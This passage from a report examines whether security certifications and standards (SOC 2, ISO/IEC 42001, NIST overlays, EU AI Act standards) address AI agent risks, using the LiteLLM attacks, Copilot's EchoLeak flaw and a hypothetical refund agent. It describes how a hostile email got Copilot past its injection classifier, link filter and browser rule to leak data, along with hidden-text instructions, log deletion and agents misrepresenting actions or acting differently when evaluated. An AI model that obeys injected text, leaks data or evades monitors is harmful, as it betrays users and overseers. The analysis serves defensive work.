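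The October attack also makes it harder to blame everything on Delve. LiteLLM had switched compliance firms and obtained a new report, but attackers still got malware into a release. Nobody has alleged that the new audit was also false, and if it wasn't, cheating auditors can't be the only problem with generic standards.

### What an honest audit could have caught

No SOC 2 auditor would have caught the March compromise as it happened, because the malicious LiteLLM releases came only five days after the malicious Trivy ones, far too soon for a periodic audit. But an auditor might have flagged the pipeline's weaknesses months earlier.

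SOC 2 gives an auditor grounds to do so. TechInformed points to criterion CC 9.2, under which an auditor can report that a company manages its vendors badly. But much depends on which controls the company has listed, as with the shop's refund limit. If LiteLLM had listed a rule that it pins every outside tool, an honest auditor could have opened the configuration file and found Trivy unpinned. If it had listed only a rule that it scans its software for flaws, the same auditor would have found Trivy running and passed the control, even though Trivy was the scanner that later stole the passwords.

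So an honest audit could have prevented the March incident, but it probably wouldn't have. It had perhaps a better chance of preventing the October one. The master key had been exposed for more than three months when the new report came out. An auditor who sampled LiteLLM's security incidents might have picked that exposure and asked for proof that somebody had revoked the key. That would have taken the right audit period, a scope that included the agent platform, and some luck with the sample. The audit couldn't have caught the relaxed approval rule, because LiteLLM introduced it weeks after the report was finished.

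After March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway software. LiteLLM then fixed several flaws, including a critical one that could let an attacker bypass the login check in deployments with a certain optional setting. SOC 2 auditors who sample procedures would be unlikely to find a flaw like that. But the gateway audit didn't stop the October attack either, because the attacker got in with a forgotten key and didn't need a flaw in the product.

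### Why the case concerns certificates more than agents

Both incidents were software supply chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a component that other companies install. In neither case did a language model obey a hostile email or exceed its task. Trend Micro found that the March campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure, and a payroll package with the same pipeline could have been compromised the same way. AI gateways attract thieves mainly because they store so many keys in one place. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, writes that the October incident "involved no model at all". The case is therefore good evidence that serious weaknesses can exist despite certification, but very little evidence that generic standards miss the ways agents fail.

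The GitHub token is the part of the incident most closely related to agents. LiteLLM's agents needed permission to propose changes to code, but the company gave their platform owner access to its GitHub organisation. The agents did no harm with that access, but the attacker who reached the platform gained all of it. Existing rules already cover this problem, and following CertPro's advice on agents' permissions would have left the attacker with far less to steal.

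## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a certified management system and a data leak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An employee can ask it where a project stands, and it searches that person's emails, files and chats for the answer. In March 2025 Microsoft announced that Copilot had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In June, security researchers disclosed that an outsider could have used a single email to make Copilot leak a company's internal data.

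Copilot is a better test than LiteLLM of how much a buyer can learn about prompt injection from an honest certificate. The Copilot attack worked on the language model itself, while the LiteLLM malware would have worked the same way on a payroll package. The standard was also written for AI, and there is no sign that anybody faked the audit.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. Its requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. In practice, a company decides which AI systems its management system will cover, adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks, trains its staff, runs the controls it has chosen, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

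An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the main AI governance documents. Other annexes give guidance on the controls and list sources of risk, such as a model whose performance drifts over time. The company records which controls it has chosen in a statement of applicability, as it does for ISO/IEC 27001. According to AI Verify Foundation (2024), the controls on an AI system's life cycle include verification and validation, operation and monitoring, and event logging.

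The main novelty for a company that already has ISO/IEC 27001 is the impact assessment, which considers how an AI system could affect individuals, groups or society. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that a separate document, ISO/IEC 42005, gives a method for this, but it is guidance and companies cannot be certified against it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas European law is concerned with people outside it. The contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests, because the impact assessment also covers people outside the organisation, though the company still decides how to act on the findings.

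The two-stage audit and three-year cycle are much the same as for ISO/IEC 27001. To show the scope of an audit, *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits Clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions, each about a single requirement. For each question, the assessor records the evidence, how fully the company meets the requirement and how widely it applies the practice. The finding may be conformity, an opportunity for improvement, or a minor or major nonconformity. For a product like Copilot, an auditor might pick a few features, ask for their impact assessments, and look for a record that somebody tested each feature before release.

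A company can pass many of these questions with fairly weak practices. Surve and colleagues tried their method on an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. About 90% of the audit entries conformed, but only 34% of those reached the level they treat as high assurance. They also invented the evidence, so the figures illustrate the method and don't measure how real companies perform. More importantly, they point out that conformity does not validate the technical security of the system the company manages.

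### What Microsoft's certificate covers

Bell (2025), a Microsoft manager, announced the certificate on 25 March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. The certification body Mastermind issued it for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. According to Bell, an outside auditor had confirmed that Microsoft applies a suitable framework for managing the risks of developing and running the two products. Mastermind certified how Microsoft manages these products, not the products themselves. Other Microsoft products are covered only if a certificate's scope includes them, and Microsoft (2025) announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot that July.

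Microsoft keeps the certificate and audit report on a separate portal, and the announcement doesn't describe what Mastermind examined. The fullest public account is *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, by EY, the consultancy that helped Microsoft prepare. EY did not issue the certificate, and it is not a disinterested source, since it calls itself "a long-time adviser and alliance partner" of Microsoft.

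EY's staff looked beyond policies and examined how product teams used impact assessments. They confirmed that the teams simulated harms before release, including jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get a model to ignore its rules. They also checked that Copilot's design included classifiers, programs that flag harmful prompts or answers, and examined the monitoring and alert systems. EY gives no figures for how often attacks got past these measures.

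In September 2025 Microsoft described the same work in stronger terms. Bell (2025), in a post also titled *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, wrote that EY had "validated the technical robustness" of the safeguards. EY itself wrote that it verified the safeguards were part of the design and found Microsoft's approach technically robust. By then it was public knowledge that researchers had sent an email past one of those classifiers, but neither company mentions this.

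### How EchoLeak worked

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and found the flaw in January 2025. They named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant from the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and passes it to the model with the question. Anyone can email the employee, so a stranger can get text into that material. The attacker's email contained instructions for the model. If Copilot retrieved the email for a later question, the model could follow them, taking sensitive information from the other material it had been given and putting it into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would then load the address automatically,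 as it would an image, and send the information to the attacker.

The researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email. The employee did have to ask Copilot something, but Copilot users do that routinely.

Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove links to outside sites, and a browser rule to restrict which sites Copilot's page could contact. The researchers found a way around each safeguard. They could also stop Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

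Each permission was in order on its own. The employee could read the company's documents, Copilot could read what the employee could, and people outside the company could send email. An auditor who compared a list of accounts with a list of permissions would have found nothing wrong. Ravia still considers EchoLeak a breach of least privilege, because a message from outside the company could direct what the model did with data from inside it.

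### Severity, repair and harm

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public vulnerability record, lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because it allows for damage spreading beyond the flawed component and for an attacker altering some data, while the database's score allows for neither.

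Microsoft was slow to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim contacted Microsoft after finding the flaw in January, and that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but discovered related problems in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for a flaw like this.

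No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected and said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw, as reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim knew of no victims either. Outsiders can't easily check this, since most of the evidence would be in Microsoft's logs, but the vulnerability record still listed no exploitation in November 2026.

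These dates suggest that when Microsoft announced the certificate, it had probably known about a critical flaw in the certified product for about two months and had not yet tried to fix it. This is less serious than it sounds, because Mastermind may have finished its audit before the flaw was reported. The announcement doesn't give the audit dates. Even if the audit was still under way, an unfixed flaw is not in itself a nonconformity. Every large software company has some, and an auditor would want to see that the company has a way of dealing with them.

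### Whether a conforming company could have shipped the flaw

Microsoft didn't need a risk assessment to learn about prompt injection, since it had already built a classifier to catch it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". Microsoft could therefore have listed the risk, chosen safeguards, judged the remaining risk acceptable and conformed to the standard at every step. The standard would not have corrected that judgement because, as *CORTEX* (2025) points out, it contains no technical taxonomy of AI failures and no way to score how exposed a system is. An impact assessment might have recorded that a leak of customers' data would be very serious, which would have justified more testing but would not have revealed the flaw itself.

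The control on verification and validation comes closest to one that would have caught the data leak flaw. To conform, a company decides what to test and what counts as a pass, then runs the tests and keeps the results. Aim's researchers spent months on one product and got past Copilot's defenses by combining several weaknesses. A company could honestly carry out a sensible test plan and miss that combination, and its auditor would still see complete records.

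A company can also do much more than the minimum. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends building adversarial testing into the management system. The company would plan the attacks under the operation clause, report the results under performance evaluation, and fix what it finds under improvement. The review calls the output "certification-grade evidence". This is probably the best way to use ISO/IEC 42001 against prompt injection, but the company still decides how hard to attack its own product and how many successful attacks to tolerate.

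Monitoring starts after release, so it could not have prevented the flaw from shipping, though it might have helped Microsoft fix it sooner. Microsoft watched for jailbreak attempts and other anomalies. But *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, explains that the stolen data left through one of Microsoft's own services, which would have made the traffic look fairly ordinary. Event logs are more useful afterwards, when a company has to work out whether anyone used the flaw.

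The duties concerning suppliers would have helped least. A conforming company has to check that its suppliers fit its own approach to AI, and Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A thorough review might have noted that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but the alternatives had the same weakness. Microsoft, not OpenAI, connected the model to a mailbox containing text from strangers and displayed the answers in a browser.

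Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells customers that they can use Copilot's certificate in their own compliance assessments, but must have an assessor evaluate their own controls and their implementation of Copilot. That advice is reasonable, but following it would not have helped here. As far as Aim could tell, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack. Gruss was slightly more cautious, telling Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left most organisations at risk, which leaves open the possibility that some unusual set-up was safe.

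A company could have satisfied each of these requirements and still shipped a product with the EchoLeak flaw. Microsoft had placed blocks at several points without any standard specifying where, but the blocks had holes. Koch and Wellbrock's complaint that governance documents don't specify where to block a bad action therefore explains little of this failure. Finding the holes required persistent attacks on the product, which people at another company carried out.

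### Certifying a process and certifying behaviour

A defender of the standard can answer that it requires a company to look for faults, listen when others report them and fix them, not to make a product without flaws. Microsoft had a channel for reports, the researchers used it, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details came out. *EchoLeak* describes this as a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm.

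That is a fair account of what ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to do, but it is weak evidence that the standard helped. Microsoft's security response centre investigates reports about all of the company's products, and would have received this one even if Copilot had never been certified. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the time it took to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them, which a management system for AI ought to speed up. But nobody outside Microsoft knows how many flaws its reviews caught before release, so news of one serious flaw doesn't show whether the reviews stopped many others or none.

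One advantage of a process certificate is that it can remain valid when the model changes. In 2026 Copilot passed its audit with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Since the first audit, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model, offered Anthropic's Claude models as an option and reorganised its internal reviews. A buyer could have learned little about the new models from test results for the old one. The certificate still applied because it doesn't cover how any particular model behaves, so a buyer can't learn from it whether the new models resist a hostile email any better.

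Microsoft issued at least two more advisories in 2026 for Copilot flaws that could disclose information. *CVE-2026-42824* describes its flaw in almost the same sentence as the EchoLeak advisory, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the advisory. The other is *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Both are too brief to show whether prompt injection was the cause. These advisories don't contradict a clean audit, since a company that finds flaws, fixes them and tells people is doing what the standard requires. But "zero nonconformities" did not mean that Copilot had stopped leaking information.

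A certificate for Copilot's behaviour would have to specify the product version, the attacks tested and how often those attacks succeeded. It would also go out of date when Microsoft next changed the model, which is one reason a company might prefer to certify its management system instead.

### When the assistant can also act

In EchoLeak, Copilot was mostly an assistant that read from a large amount of data and wrote an answer, although Goldman calls it an agent. This limited the damage to disclosure. It also made the attack harder, because Copilot had no tool that an attacker could order to send a file. The researchers had to get information out through the display of the answer, which the link filter and the browser rule were meant to prevent.

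An attacker doesn't need the trick if the agent can send email. The shop's refund agent is worse still, because the attacker wants the payment itself, and the shop can't block payments when it bought the agent to make them. Fixing the refund agent also solves less of the problem. Once Microsoft had fixed Copilot, the next hostile email would fail, and there was no known earlier damage to undo. If the shop fixes its agent in May, it still has to recover the money the agent wrongly paid out in April.

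A company can take this into account under ISO/IEC 42001. Roval AI's *ISO 42001 compliance for AI agents*, a vendor's guide, sensibly advises companies to assess an agent's tools together, because an agent allowed to query a database and send email can leak the database, even if each permission looks harmless alone. The guide's other evidence is poor. It describes a European financial firm whose agent began sending wealthy clients through a different identity check three weeks after certification, but it doesn't name the firm. It also lists monitoring under a different part of the standard's annex than NIST does in comparing the standard with NIST's own framework.

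The 2026 audit added Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, to the certified management system. Bell told Help Net Security that the governance framework would "scale accordingly" as Copilot gains agentic capabilities. If the shop built its refund agent in Copilot Studio, it could reasonably infer that Microsoft reviews new features before releasing them. But it would not know whether a customer's email could make the agent issue a refund. Under Microsoft's guidance, the shop is responsible for having that implementation assessed.

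## NIST and allied agencies: adapting existing security controls to agents

Security agencies in the United States and four allied countries recommend adapting companies' existing security practices to agents. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to handle agent security within their established frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems.

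This is close to CertPro's reply to Hughes, but it comes from agencies that don't sell audits. The agencies also admit that much of the adapting remains to be done. In the same guidance, they call the relevant standards immature and warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. How much a buyer can rely on existing controls therefore depends on how far anyone has adapted them.

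### How an overlay adapts a catalogue of controls

NIST publishes the main American catalogue of security controls as Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. NIST sorts the controls into twenty families, such as access control, audit and configuration management. An organisation usually starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and adjusts it. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review each user's privileges.

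NIST's catalogue of security controls is a generic standard, but its least privilege control covers both users and processes that act on their behalf. An agent can fairly be described as such a process.

A control overlay is a published adaptation of a security control catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them for particular risks, add guidance on how to apply them, and fill in values the controls leave blank. For example, a hypothetical overlay for agents might start from the control on reviewing privileges, explain that an agent's privileges include its list of tools, and require a review every thirty days and whenever the company adds a tool.

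Technology-neutral rules cover agents well only if the reader knows what to look for. An overlay would help by writing down what an informed reader would look for. An assessor who had never heard of prompt injection could find it there, along with the control it threatens. The overlay could also replace vague phrases such as "regular tracking" with a number.

An overlay would not automatically change the documents that vendors show buyers, because SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors work from other lists. The shop would benefit only if its supplier adopted the overlay or an auditor borrowed from it.

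### The overlays NIST has published so far

On 14 August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) (NIST, 2025). The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers.

In the single-agent case, one system plans and acts with limited human supervision, while in the multi-agent case, several agents coordinate their actions. The refund agent starts out as a single-agent case. If the shop later splits it into one agent that reads emails and another that makes payments, it becomes a multi-agent case, and each agent also has to decide how much to trust what the other sends it.

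In January 2026 NIST published an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop. Predictive AI estimates outcomes from past data, as in software that reviews job applications or scores borrowers. NIST asked for comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for a first public draft.

The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only that outline as of its latest update on 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper. It listed no draft or final overlay for agents, so an organization that wanted to follow NIST's adaptation of SP 800-53 for agents had a short description of the use case but no controls to apply.

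The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the project COSIS but left its earlier documents unaltered, so an "SI agent" on the new page is the same thing as an AI agent in the concept paper. The term does not imply machines more capable than people, and even a program that sorts job applications now counts as predictive SI.

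Even a finished overlay may not cover everything the shop worries about. NIST says the overlays will focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A hostile email that makes the agent reveal an address is a confidentiality problem, but an agent that refunds everyone who complains, because its instructions are to keep customers happy, doesn't obviously violate any of the three.

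### Other NIST work on agents

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also issued a request for information on agent security, asking where existing frameworks fall short. The responses included the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), from a non-profit that maintains standards for logging in across the internet. NIST followed the request with an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, but neither the request nor the initiative gives auditors requirements to check a company against.

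NIST's work on identity is more specific. In February its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security standards with commercial products, proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to apply existing standards to agents. One is OAuth, which already lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. Another is SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities.

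The paper's questions to readers show how much is unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They also ask how to make an agent's log tamper-proof, how to trace an action back to the person who authorised it, and which controls prevent prompt injection or limit the damage afterwards. These questions cover most of what a buyer would want an auditor to confirm.

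Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session. The NIST team drew on them for its August blog post, *Back to the Future*, which argues that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. The second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. NIST had said in August that it would cover principles for durable agent design. Such principles can guide developers, but the project's planned end product is a practice guide with example implementations.

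The American government has the same problem with its own AI agents. According to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, it has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, August 2026).

### Why a shared account breaks accountability

A service account is a login for a program. Suppose the shop has one called "refunds", set up years ago for a program that refunds cancelled orders overnight. Two clerks know the password and use the account when the web form is down. When the shop adds the agent, a developer gives it the same login because the permissions are already in place.

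The payment system then records that "refunds" paid £400 at 14:02. The time rules out the overnight program, but the agent or either clerk could have made the payment. If a clerk made it, that clerk can blame the agent. The record lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later. NIST says this matters especially for financial transactions and health information.

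The shared account must also have every permission that any of its users needs, so the agent, like the overnight program, can refund hundreds of orders at once. And if the agent misbehaves, the shop can't lock it out without also locking out the clerks and the overnight program.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log could then record that the refund agent made the payment under the customer service manager's authority. This extends the old rule against sharing passwords to agents, and the shop could follow it with existing products.

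The credentials should also expire quickly. Many developers give an agent a long-lived API key, a secret string that gives access to a service. NIST explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone with a copy can call the service. If LiteLLM's exposed master key had expired after an hour, the October attacker would have needed another way in.

Some people in the industry think that using existing identity systems more strictly is not enough. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that those systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist briefly, update itself and act for many users at once. It recommends giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity, bound to claims that other systems can verify. In practice this is fairly close to what NIST recommends, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to call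 it repairing existing systems or replacing them.

A reader who commented under NIST's August post raised a more serious objection, that permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. If the refund agent follows instructions in a hostile email and pays out money, a perfect identity system will correctly record that the agent paid, but it won't prevent the payment. The shop still loses the money, though it can trace the payment to that agent sooner and shut the agent off without stopping the shop's other work.

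Customers may also send their own agents. If a customer gives an agent her password and tells it to claim a refund, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST considers these consumer cases harder because a company has little or no control over the customer's agent. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase.

### The May 2026 guidance from six agencies

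The May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is the most complete official advice so far. It divides agent risks into five categories, which only partly match the shop's five failures.

| Category | An example from the guidance | Closest failure at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments | Excessive permissions |
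| Design and configuration | A system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again | Excessive permissions |
| Behaviour | An agent installing a security patch also deletes firewall logs, because an insider's request included that instruction | Obeying hostile text, or exceeding the task |
| Structural | One agent invents a result and other agents accept it as true | None, while the shop has a single agent |
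| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment and nobody can tell which one caused the error | No record of why it acted |

The purchasing agent is what the agencies call a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Its actions look normal in the logs because it has permission to approve payments. The agencies don't treat changes after an update as a separate category, but they recommend testing agents with different models and tools and keeping a way to return to an earlier version.

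The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent moves money and reads customers' records, so under a strict reading it could do little more than draft refunds for a clerk to approve. Many organisations already use agents beyond these limits, and the agencies note at the start of the guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

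If an organisation does deploy agents, the agencies recommend starting with narrow access and widening it in stages. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the case to a person. The agencies also recommend isolating each agent from systems it doesn't need, so that a failure does less damage elsewhere.

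Human approval becomes less effective when people get too many requests, a problem the May guidance hardly discusses. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people start clicking "allow" without reading the requests. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding employees with login prompts until somebody accepts one. If a clerk at the shop has to approve three hundred refunds a day, most for £20, the clerk's approval soon provides little protection. The shop could require approval only for refunds above £200, but an attacker who learned the threshold would stay below it. NIST also mentions having a person approve the agent's plan once instead of approving every step.

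The agencies conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The shop, for example, might hold each refund for a day so that somebody can cancel a suspicious batch. Customers would wait longer, and the shop would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for. This advice is probably the most useful in the guidance because it doesn't depend on anyone having found every flaw in advance.

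However, a supplier's claim to follow the guidance is its own account of its work, and a buyer can't treat it as a certificate. The guidance has no pass mark, and nobody inspects the companies that follow it. The agencies recommend "regular" security assessments without giving an interval, which leaves the decision to the company, much as NIST's risk framework does.

### The refund agent under four controls

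Without an overlay, the shop has to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue itself. The catalogue covers access enforcement, least privilege, audit logging and change management in some form, and SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors examine similar controls. The adaptations below draw on the May guidance, but the refund agent and its details are hypothetical.

Access enforcement means a system carries out only the requests the organisation has authorised. On an ordinary reading, the shop gives the agent's account the right to use the payment system, which checks the account when the agent logs in. An auditor would compare the list of accounts with the list of approved users and find the agent on both.

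The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central service outside the agent to check every request. If the agent handles refunds by email, the service would look up the order for each tool call, confirm that it belongs to the customer whose email the agent is handling, and compare the refund with the price. If an email about a blender contains an instruction in white text to refund every order in the account, the service would allow the blender refund and refuse the others.

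The agent could still wrongly refund the blender. The customer might have written in the same white text that a supervisor had inspected the jug and approved the refund, when the jug was undamaged. The request would pass access enforcement because the order, customer and amount are all correct. A customer can lie to a clerk too, but a fake approval would not fool a clerk who never sees the hidden text. Access enforcement limits this failure to one order per email but does not prevent it.

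Least privilege concerns how much the shop should authorise the agent to do. An ordinary reviewer would ask what the agent's job requires, conclude that it needs to read orders and issue refunds, and remove every other permission, such as the right to change prices. The reviewer would check again next quarter whether the agent had gained any permissions it didn't need.

Under the adapted interpretation, the agent has almost no standing permissions. When an email arrives, the shop's software issues a credential that works only for the order in question and only up to its price, then cancels the credential when the case closes. The shop might also have one agent read emails and another handle payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separating such roles, though doing so introduces the structural risks they describe for groups of agents.

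Narrow permissions work well when the task is predictable. But if the customer adds that a toaster from another order is also broken, the agent needs a second credential, and someone has to decide whether the software should grant it automatically. Booth and colleagues ask their readers a more general version of this question.

The remaining failure is an agent being too generous within its permissions. Suppose 300 customers complain in a week about orders averaging £40, and the shop's staff would have refunded half of them. An agent that refunds everyone pays out £12,000 instead of £6,000, even though every refund is for the right order and the right amount. A weekly budget would cap the loss, but the shop would have to set it high enough to cover a week when a whole batch of blenders really was faulty.

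A conventional audit log records the account, action, time and result. This is enough to reconstruct how a web form handled a refund, because anyone can read the program to see why it paid. An auditor can sample twenty-five refunds and check that each has a complete entry.

An agent's log also needs to record what the decision was based on. The shop would keep the email, the text the agent retrieved, each tool call with its details, the permission service's answer, and the versions of the model and instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents in areas where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. With these controls, the agent in their firewall example could have installed the patch without destroying the evidence.

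A full record would show the hidden sentence and the payment that followed, but it would not prove that the sentence caused the payment. The agencies also recommend recording the agent's internal reasoning, but warn that agents can misrepresent their actions. An investigator could test whether the sentence caused the payment by running the case again without it. This would take many attempts because models vary from run to run, and it would work only while the supplier still offered the same version of the model. The adapted control therefore greatly reduces the fourth failure, the missing record of why the agent acted, but does not always eliminate it.

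Change management is the control that applies to updates. In most companies, it covers changes the company makes itself. A developer proposes new code, a colleague reviews it, someone tests it, and a manager approves the release. If the model's supplier releases a new version, nobody at the company has changed any code, so the procedure may never start.

The shop can fix this by requiring approval for any change to the model, its instructions, the tool descriptions or the permissions. It would ask for a fixed version of the model, test any new version on saved emails before switching, and keep the old one available in case of trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar measures, including an approved list of tools and versions. An auditor could check all of this from records, so this is perhaps the easiest of the four adaptations to add to an ordinary SOC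 2 audit.

The tests may still miss the change. Suppose the new model obeys one hostile email in a hundred. If the shop tries 200 independent hostile emails, it has a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of seeing no failures. Real attackers also write emails that aren't in the shop's collection. The agencies acknowledge that the results of current evaluation methods can change after minor rewording, and that these methods only partly reflect real use. They say these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and add that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The change record can show that the shop ran its tests and the new model passed, but how much that result means depends on which attacks the shop tried. NIST has run its own hijacking tests on agents.

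## The EU AI Act and its technical standards applied to agents

Companies can legally ignore the agencies' guidance, but the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is binding on those that sell or use AI systems in the European Union. Hughes listed the Act among the frameworks that never mention agents, and he is right that the word is absent. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a legal analysis from April 2026, confirms that neither the Act nor its draft technical standards use "agent" as a legal category. According to the analysis, this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture.

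### How legal duties become technical standards

The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It requires only disclosure for some other systems, and little or nothing for the rest.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, assessing creditworthiness, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

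The Act places most duties on the provider, which puts the system on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, build in logging, explain the system to deployers, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system.

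These requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires a system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use or performance, but it doesn't list attacks to test. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such detail. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee drafts them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law.

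If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities start by assuming that it meets the law. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this "presumption of conformity" to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it the provider follows. A provider may also prove compliance without following the standards. If a standard omits a risk, the provider still has the legal duty but must work out for itself how to meet it.

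Of the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems need an outside assessment, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Other providers assess their own systems, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and enter the system in an EU database. A hiring agent could therefore go on sale before any outsider has examined it, which is less scrutiny than a SOC 2 report involves. Authorities can demand the documentation and source code later.

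### Which standards are finished and when the duties apply

By December 2026, only one of the main standards was known to have completed the process. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal by October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for formal comment in May 2026 |
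| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for formal comment in May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 and 2 | Logging, transparency and oversight; accuracy and robustness | Working drafts in April 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; data quality | Working drafts in April 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The dates for the two drafts out for comment come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the catalogue entry for its *prEN 18282*.

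EN 18286 is a management system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. The draft released for comment required a provider to list every requirement that applied to its system and choose a way to meet each one. One option is to follow a harmonised standard, but most of the requirements don't have one yet, so the presumption of conformity available today covers only how a provider organises its work.

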